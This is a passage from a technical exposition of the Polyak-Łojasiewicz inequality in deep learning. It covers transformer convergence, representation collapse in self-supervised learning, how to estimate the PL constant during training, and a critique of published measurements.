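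An earlier theorem guarantees that last condition only when the step size shrinks over time. The linear rate requires a fixed step size, and for that case Aich and colleagues assume that gradient descent stays in the region. The older proofs used large width to guarantee this, so Aich and colleagues removed the width requirement partly by assuming its main consequence. They present the result as a sufficient local condition, not as an explanation of fast training in general, and they tested its ingredients in experiments on image classifiers.

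Barboni and colleagues instead satisfy the criterion by starting with a small loss. They study gradient flow for an idealised transformer with infinitely many layers and attention heads, trained on N sequences. Let λ₀ now be the smallest eigenvalue, averaged over depth, of the part of the kernel that comes from the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on. The loss converges linearly to zero if it starts below Cλ₀³/N³ for some constant C. As in the criterion above, the cube arises because a smaller λ₀ both lengthens the path and shrinks the ball.

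Much of their paper shows that λ₀ can be positive. For finite sets of tokens drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the condition they need holds with probability 1. It can hold even if all the value matrices start at zero, which makes every attention layer output zero. The shortcuts then pass the tokens through unchanged, and the derivatives with respect to the value matrices still differ between inputs, so the tangent kernel is not necessarily singular at this starting point.

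However, the theorem severely restricts the starting loss. Increasing the number of sequences tenfold reduces the permitted loss by a factor of at least 1,000. When the value matrices are zero, the whole transformer copies its input, so the theorem applies only if the targets are already close to the input tokens.

### When every input gets the same embedding

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on data without labels. The encoder turns each input into a vector called an embedding, and a typical loss is lower when two altered views of the same image, such as different crops, have similar embeddings. In complete collapse, all inputs get the same embedding. Whether gradient dominance helps depends on whether collapse is a minimum, a saddle point or another kind of point of the loss.

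**Collapse as a global minimum.** If the loss only rewards agreement between views, a constant encoder minimizes it. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, prove that this remains true when the model must also predict the embeddings of hidden image patches. A constant encoder, with a predictor that returns the same constant, brings both the agreement and prediction terms to zero.

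When collapsed features minimize the loss, gradient dominance speeds up the collapse. Suppose an encoder maps a number x to wx, and the difference between two views of the same input has mean square s². The expected loss, half the squared distance between the embeddings, is ½s²w². It satisfies the PL inequality everywhere with constant s², and gradient flow shrinks w in proportion to e^{−s²t}, so w approaches 0 faster when the PL constant is larger.

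Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, give each class label a trainable embedding and penalise the squared distance between each sample's embedding and that of its label. If each sample belongs to exactly one class, the loss has many minima, and from a typical initialisation the label embeddings settle at different points. If a fraction r of the samples is ambiguous, and the loss pulls each of these towards every label's embedding, the label embeddings all coincide at every minimum.

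Their loss is a convex quadratic, so it satisfies the PL inequality everywhere, with a constant close to r when each class has many samples. In units where a sample approaches its label at rate 1, the labels approach each other at rate r. With 5% ambiguous samples, the model fits its data within a few units of time and then collapses over about 20 units. Yao and colleagues saw the same two stages in real networks trained on two image datasets. Training accuracy rose quickly and later fell, while the loss kept decreasing.

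One remedy, used by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, is to add a penalty that is positive whenever the embeddings coincide, so that a constant encoder no longer reaches zero loss. Another, used in many methods, is a "stop-gradient", which treats one of the two embeddings as a fixed target when computing the update. Yao and colleagues show that combining a stop-gradient with a trainable linear map on the other embedding creates resting points at which the labels stay apart. The stop-gradient leaves the loss unchanged, but the updates are no longer steepest descent on it, so a PL inequality for the loss does not determine where such a run ends. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, accuracy stayed high and the loss levelled off well above the very small values it had reached during collapse.

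A third option is to take the targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. This alone does not permanently prevent collapse. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that if the encoder converges to a collapsed state, a running average of its weights converges to the same state.

**Collapse as a saddle.** Some losses reward variety directly. In *Centroid Spectral Coupling*, Sepanj, Ghojogh and colleagues (2026) scale all embeddings to length 1, average the two views of each image to get a vector c_i, and compute the eigenvalues λ_j of the mean of c_i c_iᵀ. If q is the smaller of the batch size and the embedding dimension, their loss is

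1 − ((1 + κ)/q) Σ λ_j/(λ_j + κ/q),

where κ > 0 sets the balance between agreement and variety. The loss is zero only if the views agree perfectly and all q eigenvalues are equal. At complete collapse with perfect agreement, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, which gives a loss of (q − 1)/(q + κ).

The smallest case shows why this point is a strict saddle. Suppose two images have two-dimensional embeddings at angles φ and −φ, their views agree perfectly, and κ = 1. For small φ the loss is about ⅓ − 1.8φ², so it curves downward as the embeddings separate. The loss reaches zero at φ = 45°, where the embeddings are perpendicular.

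As in the proof for linear attention, the loss also acts as a barrier to complete collapse. A completely collapsed batch has a loss of at least (q − 1)/(q + κ), so a run cannot collapse completely if its loss on a batch starts below this level and does not rise. Partial collapse is still possible. With q = 128 and κ = 10, the barrier is 0.92, but even a loss of 0.5 guarantees only that the averaged embeddings span at least 11 of the 128 dimensions.

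Contrastive losses, which also push the embeddings of different images apart, do not have collapse as a global minimum either. Near collapse, however, all the other images look equally similar, so the push has no preferred direction. Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that it therefore stalls where it is most needed. In their small-scale experiments, a contrastive model without an explicit penalty did not collapse, but it reached 51.6% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for a model with the penalty.

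**Collapse that is stationary only for shared changes.** *REFINE* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder for vehicle trajectories together with a decoder that reconstructs them. It analyses a collapsed state in which every trajectory gets the embedding c and the decoder always returns the average trajectory. Moving c for all trajectories at once does not change the squared reconstruction error to first order, because the individual errors average to zero. The state is not a critical point if each embedding can move separately. Shifting each one to reduce its own error then lowers the loss to first order, provided that moving an embedding changes the decoder's output along the directions in which the trajectories differ.

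Only the reconstruction term can supply a nonzero gradient at collapse here, because the gradient of a symmetric contrastive loss is exactly zero when all embeddings coincide. Yang and colleagues also prove linear convergence, but they assume that the whole objective satisfies the PL inequality, which they acknowledge neural networks may not satisfy. That assumption already excludes every critical point above the minimum, so the convergence result is not independent evidence that training escapes collapse.

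### From embeddings back to parameters

Training changes the embeddings through the encoder's parameters, and the tangent kernel K links the two. Let J now be the matrix of derivatives of a batch's embeddings, stacked in one vector, with respect to those parameters, so that K = JJᵀ. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, the parameter gradient is Jᵀg, and its squared length is gᵀKg. To first order, training therefore cannot follow a descent direction in embedding space if K is zero in that direction. Yang and colleagues assume that some change in the encoder's parameters produces the separate shifts that lower the loss. They need this assumption to conclude that the parameter gradient is not zero.

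The same problem affects saddles. At a collapsed state where g = 0 and the loss has Hessian H with respect to the embeddings, its Hessian with respect to the parameters is JᵀHJ. This matrix has a negative eigenvalue only if changing the parameters can move the embeddings in a direction in which the loss curves downward. Sepanj and colleagues note that a strict saddle in the space of normalised embeddings does not guarantee escape when a network is trained. They observed no collapse in their experiments, even in the first epochs, and suggest restarting from different random weights if it occurs.

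In their two-image case, the escape time depends strongly on the encoder. The inputs are 1 and −1, and the encoder maps x to the vector (1, wx), scaled to length 1. The collapsed state, w = 0, is a strict saddle, and gradient flow from w = 0.01 takes about 0.65 units of time to bring the angle φ to 0.1. Adding a layer changes this vector to (1, awx). For small weights the loss is then about ⅓ − 1.8a²w², and its Hessian at a = w = 0 is zero, so the strict saddle in embedding space becomes a degenerate saddle in parameter space. Gradient flow from a = w = 0.01 takes about 1,400 units of time to reach the same angle.

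## How to estimate the constant during training

Computing the PL ratio ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2(f(x) − f*)) takes only one gradient and one loss value if f* is known, but it usually isn't, and most gradients computed during training are noisy. The ratio can also suggest that the inequality holds in a run that ends at a saddle.

### A measuring schedule

A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Save the weights at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then once per epoch (one pass through the training data). The measurements can then wait until the run is over.
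2. At each checkpoint, compute the loss and gradient over the whole training set. Include any penalty terms, switch off dropout and freeze normalisation statistics, so that every measurement concerns the same function.
3. Compute the ratio twice, once with a lower bound in place of f* and once with the lowest loss found so far.
4. On plateaus and at the end of the run, estimate the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian.
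5. Estimate the smoothness constant L from the change in the gradient divided by the distance moved, since the convergence rate depends on μ/L.

Computing a full gradient takes about as long as one epoch of training, so 30 measurements add about 15% to a run of 200 epochs. Curvature takes longer to compute. In *COCKPIT*, Schneider, Dangel and Hennig (2021) timed a monitoring package on a small image classifier. Tracking basic gradient statistics at every step made training take 1.5 times as long. Tracking the full set, which includes the largest Hessian eigenvalue, made it take 21 times as long at every step and 1.3 times as long at every 64th step. They also suggest spacing measurements logarithmically, because much can change in the first hundred steps while the loss stays flat.

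### Bracketing the unknown minimum

Balboni and Bacciu (2022), in *An Empirical Verification of Wide Networks Theory*, set f* to zero, reasoning that their networks have enough parameters to fit the data. Aich and colleagues use the final training loss instead. If the loss cannot be negative, zero is at most f*, so using it can make the gap too large and the ratio too small. The final loss is at least f*, so using it can make the ratio too large, and the true ratio lies between the two estimates.

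Take f(x) = 0.05 + ½x², whose PL ratio is exactly 1, and suppose the run stops at a loss of 0.06.

| Current loss | Ratio with zero | True ratio | Ratio with final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.29 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.061 | 0.18 | 1 | 11 |

The bracket is tight early in training but nearly useless at the end, where the upper estimate diverges because its denominator goes to zero. Aich and colleagues therefore measure the ratio only in a middle window, epochs 20 to 200 of 250 in their main experiment. Excluding the final epochs is sensible, but excluding the early ones makes the result irrelevant to escape, since an initial plateau would occur there. The choice of f* also matters least in those early epochs.

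Both bounds on f* can be tightened. If another run of the same network on the same data reaches a lower loss, that loss is a better upper bound. Contradictory labels can raise the lower bound. For example, if two identical inputs have labels 0 and 1, no network can bring their average loss, ½(output − label)², below ⅛.

### A saddle that looks like a minimum

Gradient descent on ½(uv − 1)² converges to the saddle at the origin when it starts on the line u = −v. The table shows the run from (1, −1) with step size ¼, using the limit of the loss, ½, as the final loss. The secant quantity ⟨∇f(x), x − x_T⟩/‖x − x_T‖² is used to test the restricted secant inequality with the end point x_T in place of the nearest minimiser.

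| Step | Loss | PL ratio with final loss | PL ratio with zero | Secant quantity | Smallest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0.518 | 1.03 | 0.036 | 1.02 | −1.02 |
| 10 | 0.501 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Using the final loss as f* makes the PL ratio settle at 1 and the gap shrink by a steady 44% per step, which looks like linear convergence to a minimum. With the true f*, which is zero here, the ratio falls toward zero. The secant quantity is misleading in the same way as the first estimate because it also treats the end point as a solution.

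A short calculation explains the value 1. Let ρ be the PL ratio, with any fixed number below the current loss in place of f*, and let κ be the curvature of the loss along the gradient, κ = ∇fᵀ(∇²f)∇f/‖∇f‖². Along the gradient flow,

dρ/dt = 2ρ(ρ − κ).

If the ratio converges to a positive value, that value must therefore be κ. At the end of a run, the ratio based on the final loss only gives the curvature along the path, which can be positive at a saddle as well as at a minimum.

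The same formula is also useful on a plateau. The points (0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, −0.01) have the same small PL ratio, but κ is about −1 at the first and +1 at the second. Its sign therefore distinguishes the run that escapes from the one that converges to the saddle.

To tell a saddle from a minimum, we need the smallest eigenvalue of the whole Hessian. A network's Hessian is too large to store, but automatic differentiation can multiply it by a vector in time proportional to that of computing one gradient. Lanczos iteration uses only these products. It starts from a random unit vector q₁, multiplies it by the Hessian, subtracts the components along the vectors found so far, scales the remainder to length 1 to get q₂, and repeats the process with q₂. After k rounds, the numbers q_iᵀ(∇²f)q_j form a small k × k matrix whose extreme eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian.

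Apart from rounding error, the smallest eigenvalue of the Lanczos matrix is never below the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. A clearly negative result therefore proves that the loss curves downward in some direction, while a positive result may only mean that k was too small. The starting vector must be random because Lanczos iteration started from the gradient can miss the negative eigenvalue. This happens on the line u = −v, where the gradient is an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue.

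Running the iteration on a fixed subset of the data reduces the computation. If a product takes twice as much computation as a gradient, 20 products on a tenth of the data take as much as four epochs. The next step is to move along the eigenvector for the negative eigenvalue and compute the loss on all the data. After step 10 in the table, moving both weights up by 1 lowers the loss from 0.501 to less than 0.000001. The point reached at step 10 was not a minimum, and the new loss is a much better upper bound on f*.

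This check is weaker at degenerate saddles. When the three-layer example converges to the origin from (−0.01, −0.01, −0.01), the smallest Hessian eigenvalue starts at only about −0.01 and tends to zero. In such cases, a better test is to perturb the parameters randomly by a moderate amount and continue training. A negative eigenvalue midway through training does not by itself show that the run is stuck, since a run that is escaping a saddle also has one.

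### Correcting for mini-batch noise

Training code usually logs the gradient norm of the current batch. Its square is too large on average. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients on single examples, and g_B is the average gradient on a batch of B independently drawn examples, then

E‖g_B‖² = ‖∇f‖² + tr(Σ)/B.

The last term does not shrink when the true gradient does, so it can hide a plateau. The inner product of the gradients on two independent batches has no such bias. Each gradient is the true one plus an error that averages zero, and because the errors are independent, every term that contains one averages zero. With m batches g₁, …, g_m, the average over all pairs is

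(‖Σg_i‖² − Σ‖g_i‖²)/(m(m − 1)).

Computing it requires only a running sum of the gradients and a running sum of their squared norms.

At (0.01, 0.01), for example, the two-weight loss has ‖∇f‖² = 0.0002. Suppose single-example gradients have normally distributed noise with variance ½ in each coordinate, so that tr(Σ) = 1, and that B = 100.

| Estimate of ‖∇f‖² | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
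| Squared norm of one batch gradient | 0.0102 | 0.010 |
| Inner product of two batch gradients | 0.0002 | 0.007 |
| All pairs among 10,000 batches | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |

The squared norm is 51 times too large on average, and so is the PL ratio computed from it. The inner product is right on average, but its value for a single pair of batches is too noisy to use and is often negative. Reducing the error to 10% takes 10,000 batches, or a million per-example gradients. If the training set has fewer than a million examples, computing the full gradient takes less computation and is exact. Aich and colleagues did this for an image classifier, accumulating the gradient over all 25,000 training images every epoch. For larger data sets, the estimates should be averaged before dividing by the gap, and the negative ones should be kept, since dropping them biases the average upward.

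Averaging the squared gradient norms of single examples is even worse, because it adds all of tr(Σ). Balboni and Bacciu write the ratio in this form at one point and argue that it smooths the measurement. But in the earlier example of two inputs with the same features h and opposite labels, the true PL ratio is zero, while the averaged version gives ‖h‖² and hides the collapse.

### Other quantities to log

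**Tangent kernel.** For squared loss, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is a lower bound on the PL ratio, but computing it for a large data set is impractical. Aich and colleagues compute it on 100 fixed inputs every five epochs. This overestimates the eigenvalue, because adding inputs cannot raise it. They divide the kernel by the number of inputs to match a loss averaged over examples, so the eigenvalue for all n inputs is at most 100/n times the one for the subset. They measured about 0.06 at the end of a run with 11,982 images, so the eigenvalue for the full set was at most about 0.0005. The subset can still show a trend, or a collapse among its own inputs.

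The distance between the current parameters and their starting point gives an upper bound on the PL constant. If a gradient flow moves a distance r from its start, no constant above 2(f(x₀) − f*)/r² can hold along its path. For the flow from (0.01, 0.01) to (1, 1), this bound is 0.51, far above the lowest ratio of 0.0002. A small distance doesn't show that the constant is large, because a run that is stuck also stays near its start. Proofs that keep training within a region also need a limit on this distance.

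**The exponent.** The slope of log‖∇f‖ plotted against log(f − f*) estimates the Łojasiewicz exponent θ. Islamov and colleagues use the last loss in place of f* and test several exponents by computing

2 log‖∇f‖ − 2θ log(f − f*),

which must stay above log(2μ) throughout the run. The result is sensitive to f*. If the substitute is too high, the slope near the end falls towards zero, and if it is too low, the slope becomes very steep. Only a stretch on which both substitutes give similar slopes is informative. Even then, a slope of ½ does not rule out a saddle, as the run on u = −v has that slope too.

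**Secant and error-bound quantities.** The secant quantity is ⟨∇f(x), x − x_T⟩/‖x − x_T‖², and the error-bound quantity is ‖∇f(x)‖/‖x − x_T‖, where x_T is the end point of the run. Because both require x_T, Islamov and colleagues train twice with the same random seed and switch off non-deterministic GPU operations so that the second run retraces the first. Saving checkpoints during the first run makes the second unnecessary. Unlike the PL ratio, the secant quantity has a sign that indicates direction. A negative value means that the gradient step moves away from x_T, although the loss may still be falling quickly.

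**Feature rank.** Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the features on a fixed batch. The effective rank (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i² is more useful than a count of non-zero eigenvalues, which misses most collapses because noise keeps every eigenvalue slightly above zero. With one eigenvalue of 1 and 99 of 0.01, the effective rank is 3.9, while the count is 100. The batch should contain more inputs than there are features, since the batch size also limits the rank. The effective rank detects lost variety in the features, but the gradient must be measured to tell whether training has slowed.

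In reinforcement learning, the probability of the best action controls the non-uniform inequality, but you can measure it only when you know the best action. Sampling estimates small values poorly. If 100 samples contain no correct answer, the 95% upper limit on the probability is still 3%. If you have a correct answer, you can compute a language model's log-probability for it directly. Exponentiating that gives a lower bound on the total probability of all correct answers.

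### One path and the region around it

The lowest ratio measured on a path is an upper bound on the PL constant of any region that contains the path. A convergence proof for the region would need a lower bound, which this measurement does not provide. For x² + 3 sin²x, gradient descent from x = 3 with step size 1/8 has a lowest measured ratio of 0.180. This is slightly above the PL constant of about 0.175 because no step lands exactly on the point where the ratio is smallest. The difference can be much larger. In the two-weight example, the ratio stays above 25 on the flow from (0, 5), but any region that includes the saddle has a PL constant of zero.

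More seeds make a stronger test, and so does a direct search for bad points nearby. The gradient of the PL ratio is

∇ρ = ((∇²f)∇f − ρ∇f)/(f − f*),

which takes one Hessian-vector product to compute. Following −∇ρ leads to flatter places, and in the two-weight example it leads straight to the saddle. Such a search can refute a claimed constant but cannot confirm one.

For the path itself, the individual ratios are more informative than their minimum. Balboni and Bacciu prove that with step size 1/L,

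f(x_k) − f* ≤ (f(x₀) − f*) · (1 − ρ(x₀)/L) ⋯ (1 − ρ(x_{k−1})/L).

In the x² + 3 sin²x example, the product over the first eight steps guarantees that the gap falls by 98%, while using the lowest ratio for every step guarantees only 17%. A good check on the whole measurement is to predict the next decrease in the loss from the measured values of μ and L and compare it with the actual decrease.

*Trajectory-Restricted Optimization Conditions and Geometry-Aware Linear Convergence* (Chaudhry, Monod and Yano, 2026) develops a theory in which the inequality needs to hold only on the sets a run passes through. One example is the LASSO, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero. Once the set of zero weights stops changing, a better constant applies. This suggests giving a separate constant for each phase of training. On the flow from (0.01, 0.01), the lowest ratio is 0.0002 before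 the weights reach 0.5 and 0.5 afterwards.

### Cross-entropy, weight decay and other optimisers

Most classifiers and language models minimise cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct label. For one example with two classes, this loss is log(1 + e^{−z}), where z measures how strongly the model favours the correct class. If z is treated as the parameter, the PL ratio is 0.05 at z = −10, 0.18 at z = 0 and 0.003 at z = 5. The ratio is small when the model is confidently wrong because the gradient is bounded while the loss is not. It also tends to zero as z grows, because the gradient then shrinks in proportion to the loss rather than to its square root. A falling PL ratio late in training is therefore normal. At that stage, the ratio ‖∇f‖/(f − f*), which corresponds to an exponent of 1, is easier to interpret because it approaches 1 in this example.

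Balboni and Bacciu use a weaker condition for cross-entropy, ‖∇f(x)‖‖x − x*‖ ≥ √μ(f(x) − f*). Its drawback is that it depends on the distance to a minimiser x*, and no finite minimiser exists if the network can classify every example correctly with growing confidence. They use the loss and a Lipschitz constant to estimate this distance, but that gives only a lower bound. The estimate can therefore be far too small, which would make the predicted progress too fast.

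**Weight decay.** A penalty on large weights changes both the gradient and the minimum. Adding 0.05(u² + v²) to the two-weight loss raises the minimum from 0 to 0.095. If f* is still set to zero, the estimated ratio tends to zero even when training succeeds, while the true ratio near the minima does not fall below about 0.2. Leaving the penalty out of the gradient makes the estimate too large near the minimum, because the gradient of the data term alone has length 0.13 there.

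Some optimisers shrink the weights in a step separate from the gradient update. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss. With adaptive methods it generally is not, so the updates no longer follow the gradient of the measured function. *On the Convergence of Muon and Beyond* (2025) analyses one such optimiser under the PL inequality and includes extra terms in the bound on the gap.

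**Other norms.** Muon, an optimiser for the weight matrices of hidden layers, replaces the singular values of each update matrix with 1 before taking a step. The ordinary gradient norm is not the natural measure of its progress. Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025), in *Gluon*, treat such methods as steepest descent in which each layer i has its own norm. The dual norm of a layer's gradient G is the largest value of ⟨G, Z⟩ over matrices Z of norm at most 1, and the layer-wise PL condition is

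½ Σ_i ‖∇_i f(x)‖²_{(i)*} ≥ μ(f(x) − f*),

where ∇_i f is the gradient for layer i and (i)* marks the dual norm.

| Optimiser | Norm for each layer | Dual norm of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised gradient descent | Euclidean | Euclidean |
| Sign descent | largest absolute entry | sum of absolute entries |
| Muon | largest singular value | sum of singular values |

With Euclidean norms, this is the ordinary PL inequality. With Muon's norm, the measured constant can be much larger. For example, if a 1,000 × 1,000 gradient has equal singular values, its squared dual norm is 1,000 times its squared Euclidean norm. The smoothness constant L also changes with the norm, so only the ratio μ/L is comparable between optimisers. The dual norm is approximately the inner product of the gradient with its orthogonalised version, which Muon's routine can compute without a full singular value decomposition.

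The layer-wise condition gives linear convergence only if the steps shrink with the gradient. *Convergence Analysis of Muon-type Methods with Inexact LMO in the Degenerate Case* (2026) proves such a rate, under some further restrictions, for the step length

(1 − δ)‖∇_i f‖_{(i)*} / ((1 + δ)²(L_i⁰ + L_i¹‖∇_i f‖_{(i)*})),

where δ measures the error in the approximate orthogonalisation, and L_i⁰ and L_i¹ describe the layer's smoothness. Raising δ from 0.1 to 0.3 shortens the step by 44%. Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, likewise finds that less precise orthogonalisation calls for smaller steps. With a fixed learning rate, Muon moves just as far on a plateau as on a steep slope, so a small PL ratio does not imply slow movement.

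Like the ordinary PL inequality, the layer-wise condition fails at saddles, whatever the norms.

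## What measurements on neural networks have found

Measured PL ratios range from about 10 for small image classifiers to about 10⁻⁸ for a language model. The high ratios exclude the first 20 epochs of training, when an initial plateau would occur. The lowest ratios come from runs that began with a plateau but still escaped it.

### Image classifiers trained with squared loss

Aich and colleagues trained fully connected networks to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, using 11,982 images from MNIST. The networks had four hidden layers with softplus activations, a smooth version of ReLU. Each run lasted 250 epochs of full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss. The table gives the lowest PL ratio between epochs 20 and 200, calculated with the final loss in place of f*. It also gives the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel at the start of training, calculated on 100 fixed images.

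| Width | Step size | Kernel eigenvalue | Distance moved | Final loss | Lowest PL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.15 | 0.066 | 5.12 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.18 | 0.058 | 7.05 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.17 | 0.049 | 6.87 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.148 | 1.87 | 0.065 | 4.60 |
| 1,024 | 0.0005 | 0.148 | 0.16 | 0.053 | 14.39 |

At width 1,024 and the larger step size, the weights moved more than ten times as far as in the other runs, almost entirely in the first 50 epochs. The kernel eigenvalue fell by 83%, so the kernel-based theory no longer applied. The network still reached about the same loss as the narrowest one. With half the step size, the weights stayed close to their starting values and the eigenvalue fell by only 26%.

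The lowest ratio tripled when the step size was halved, but progress per step depends on the ratio multiplied by the step size. That product rose from 0.0046 to 0.0072, close to the 0.0069 for the width-512 network. All of these runs used a single random seed.

The ratio is much larger than the theory guarantees. For the width-512 network, the kernel eigenvalue settled at about 0.06, which is 110 times smaller than the measured ratio of 6.87. With a constant of 0.06, the theorem guarantees that the gap shrinks by at least about 1% between epochs 20 and 200, but it shrank by about 93%. The discrepancy is even larger for the full training set because its smallest eigenvalue is lower.

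A likely explanation for the discrepancy is that most of the error lies in directions where the kernel has larger eigenvalues. The results across widths support this, since the smallest eigenvalue nearly quadrupled between widths 128 and 512 while the ratio rose by only a third. Aich and colleagues instead attribute the discrepancy to a final loss well above zero. But subtracting the final loss can raise the ratio 110-fold only when the loss is within 1% of its final value, which is unlikely as early as epoch 20.

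In a second experiment, they trained a convolutional network with 736,293 parameters on 25,000 small colour photographs from five classes of CIFAR-10. They again used squared loss, but with mini-batch SGD, momentum and a decaying learning rate. For three seeds, the lowest ratios between epochs 20 and 180 were 11.9, 7.0 and 8.0, and the median was about 102. The lowest ratio also varied somewhat between runs with the same seed, because some GPU operations are not deterministic.

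### How the final loss affects these figures

Using the final loss as f* puts a floor under the measured ratio. Suppose that gradient descent takes small steps and that the gradient does not grow after epoch t. The remaining steps then lower the loss by at most about η(T − t)‖∇f(x_t)‖², where T is the last epoch. The measured ratio is therefore at least about

1/(2η(T − t)),

however low the true minimum is. For the width-512 run, this floor is 2.2 at epoch 20 and 10 at epoch 200. Halving the step size doubles it, which may explain part of the rise to 14.39.

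If the loss keeps falling and no measured gradient is exactly zero, the lowest of finitely many ratios is always positive, so only its size is informative. Aich and colleagues nevertheless treat a positive lowest ratio as a direct test of the PL inequality.

The measured gap also shrank by about 1.5% per epoch, as linear convergence predicts. But a loss that falls as 1/t, which is slower than linear convergence, would look much the same. If we subtract its value at epoch 250, the remainder shrinks by 1.6% to 2.5% per epoch between epochs 50 and 200.

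The effect is strongest for the convolutional network, whose gap fell by about four orders of magnitude. A network that outputs zero has a loss of at most ½ on this task, and the final loss was 0.0084, so the loss itself fell by a factor of at most about 60. The rest of the apparent fall comes from the subtraction. Aich and colleagues advise caution about the high median ratio for this reason.

### A language model with a tiny constant

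Islamov and colleagues trained three-layer LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next word in two text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. The models had 35 and 45 million parameters and were trained for 1,000 epochs with seven random seeds. For the PL inequality to hold along a whole run, its constant would have to be about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. With other exponents in the inequality, the constant would be between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The ratio of the squared gradient norm to the gap between the loss and its minimum was much larger near the end of training, and Islamov and colleagues suggest that the inequality may hold locally around the solution.

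Islamov and colleagues also trained a linear classifier with a sigmoid loss on a small synthetic dataset. The gradient fell to about zero while the loss was still high, which is inconsistent with any positive PL constant. They attribute this to a saddle, but the gradient could also be small because a sigmoid loss is nearly flat when the classifier is confidently wrong. For an example misclassified by a margin of 10, the loss is almost 1 and its slope is about 0.00005.

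Several differences help explain why the LSTM constant is so much smaller than those of the image classifiers.

- **Phase of training.** Islamov and colleagues included the start of training, where the LSTMs' loss had a plateau. Aich and colleagues left out the first 20 epochs.
- **Loss function.** The LSTMs used cross-entropy instead of squared loss, and its bounded gradient keeps the ratio low while the loss is high.
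- **Scale of the parameters.** The PL constant depends on the units in which we measure the parameters. If the unit is 100 times larger, the constant is 10,000 times larger, although the training problem is the same.

The scale cancels in μ/L, but neither study reports the smoothness constant L alongside the ratio. For the width-512 classifier, L was probably at most about 2,000 along the path, because gradient descent is unstable where the curvature exceeds 2/η. That would make μ/L at least about 0.003. No such estimate is possible for the LSTMs, because their optimiser normalised each step to a length that did not depend on the gradient. This also means that a tiny gradient did not necessarily make them train slowly.

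The choice of f* explains little. Both studies used the final loss, and replacing a final loss of 3.5 with zero would reduce the LSTM ratio by only about 40% early in training, when the loss is 9.

### Tests of the α-β condition

Islamov and colleagues propose that their α-β condition, which allows saddle points, describes such runs better. They tested it by looking for values of α and β, with α at least 0.1 above β, for which the condition held throughout training. They treated the end point of the run as the nearest minimiser and zero as the lowest possible loss on each batch.

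Suitable values were found for every model tested, including image classifiers, LSTMs, a translation model, a recommendation model, and Pythia language models with 70 and 160 million parameters. In small image networks, the smallest suitable values rose and then fell as width increased. They were smaller in deeper networks, and smaller with Adam than with SGD.

A language model is almost certain to pass this test. Every batch of text still has a clearly positive loss at the end of training, so raising α and β together can weaken the condition as much as necessary.

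The convergence guarantee is correspondingly weak. The LSTMs' loss levelled off at about 3.5, so the guaranteed gap cannot fall below about 7β/(α − β), however long training continues. A model that guesses evenly among 10,000 words has a loss of 9.2, only 5.7 above that level, so it already satisfies the guarantee unless β is below about 0.8(α − β).

### Whether gradients point towards the end of the run

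Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*, measured the quantities in the restricted secant inequality and the error bound, using the end point in place of a minimiser. The first quantity divided by the second is the cosine of the angle between a mini-batch gradient and the displacement from the end point. If the cosine is positive, a small enough gradient step moves towards the end point.

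The cosine was small but almost always positive. It mostly stayed between 0.0075 and 0.02 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and above 0.0018 for most of a run on the much larger ImageNet dataset. Guille-Escuret and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a transformer trained on WikiText-2 and in networks that label every pixel of aerial images. The cosine grew roughly as the square root of the batch size and was lower with Adam than with SGD.

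They conclude that training makes slow but steady progress towards its end point. If γ is the cosine of the angle between a step and the direction to the end point, a step of the best length multiplies the remaining distance by √(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.01, halving the distance takes about 14,000 such steps.

However, the end point depends on the steps that led to it, and this alone produces positive cosines. Guille-Escuret and colleagues show that each step of a high-dimensional random walk has a cosine of about 1/√(T − t) with the direction of the end point, where T − t is the number of steps left. For 150 epochs of 5,000 steps, roughly the length of the ImageNet run, the cosine is 0.0012 at the start and 0.0023 after three quarters of the steps. The ImageNet measurements are therefore weak evidence about the shape of the loss.

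However, the same procedure gave irregular and sometimes negative cosines on two artificial functions, one convex but very noisy and the other highly non-convex.

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, obtained less favourable results with a related measure. They summed ⟨∇f(x), x − x_T⟩ over a run and divided by the sum of f(x) − f(x_T), where x_T is the end point of an earlier run. This ratio is an averaged version of the quasar convexity constant. It stayed above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 for the language model BERT, but was negative for ImageNet and GPT-2. If the earlier run took a different path, the negative gradients would be less likely to point towards x_T, which may partly explain the contrast with the results of Guille-Escuret and colleagues.

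### Predicted and actual progress

Balboni and Bacciu used the local PL ratio and L to predict how much the loss would fall in each epoch. They trained fully connected networks with six and nine layers on 50 to 500 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent for 80 epochs. With both squared loss and cross-entropy, the loss fell faster than predicted in the first epochs and about as fast as predicted later.

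For squared loss, this comparison does not test the PL inequality. If ρ is the PL ratio, the predicted decrease is

ρ(f(x) − f*)/L = ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L),

so f* cancels and only the gradient and L remain. The cautious early predictions may simply reflect an overestimate of L.

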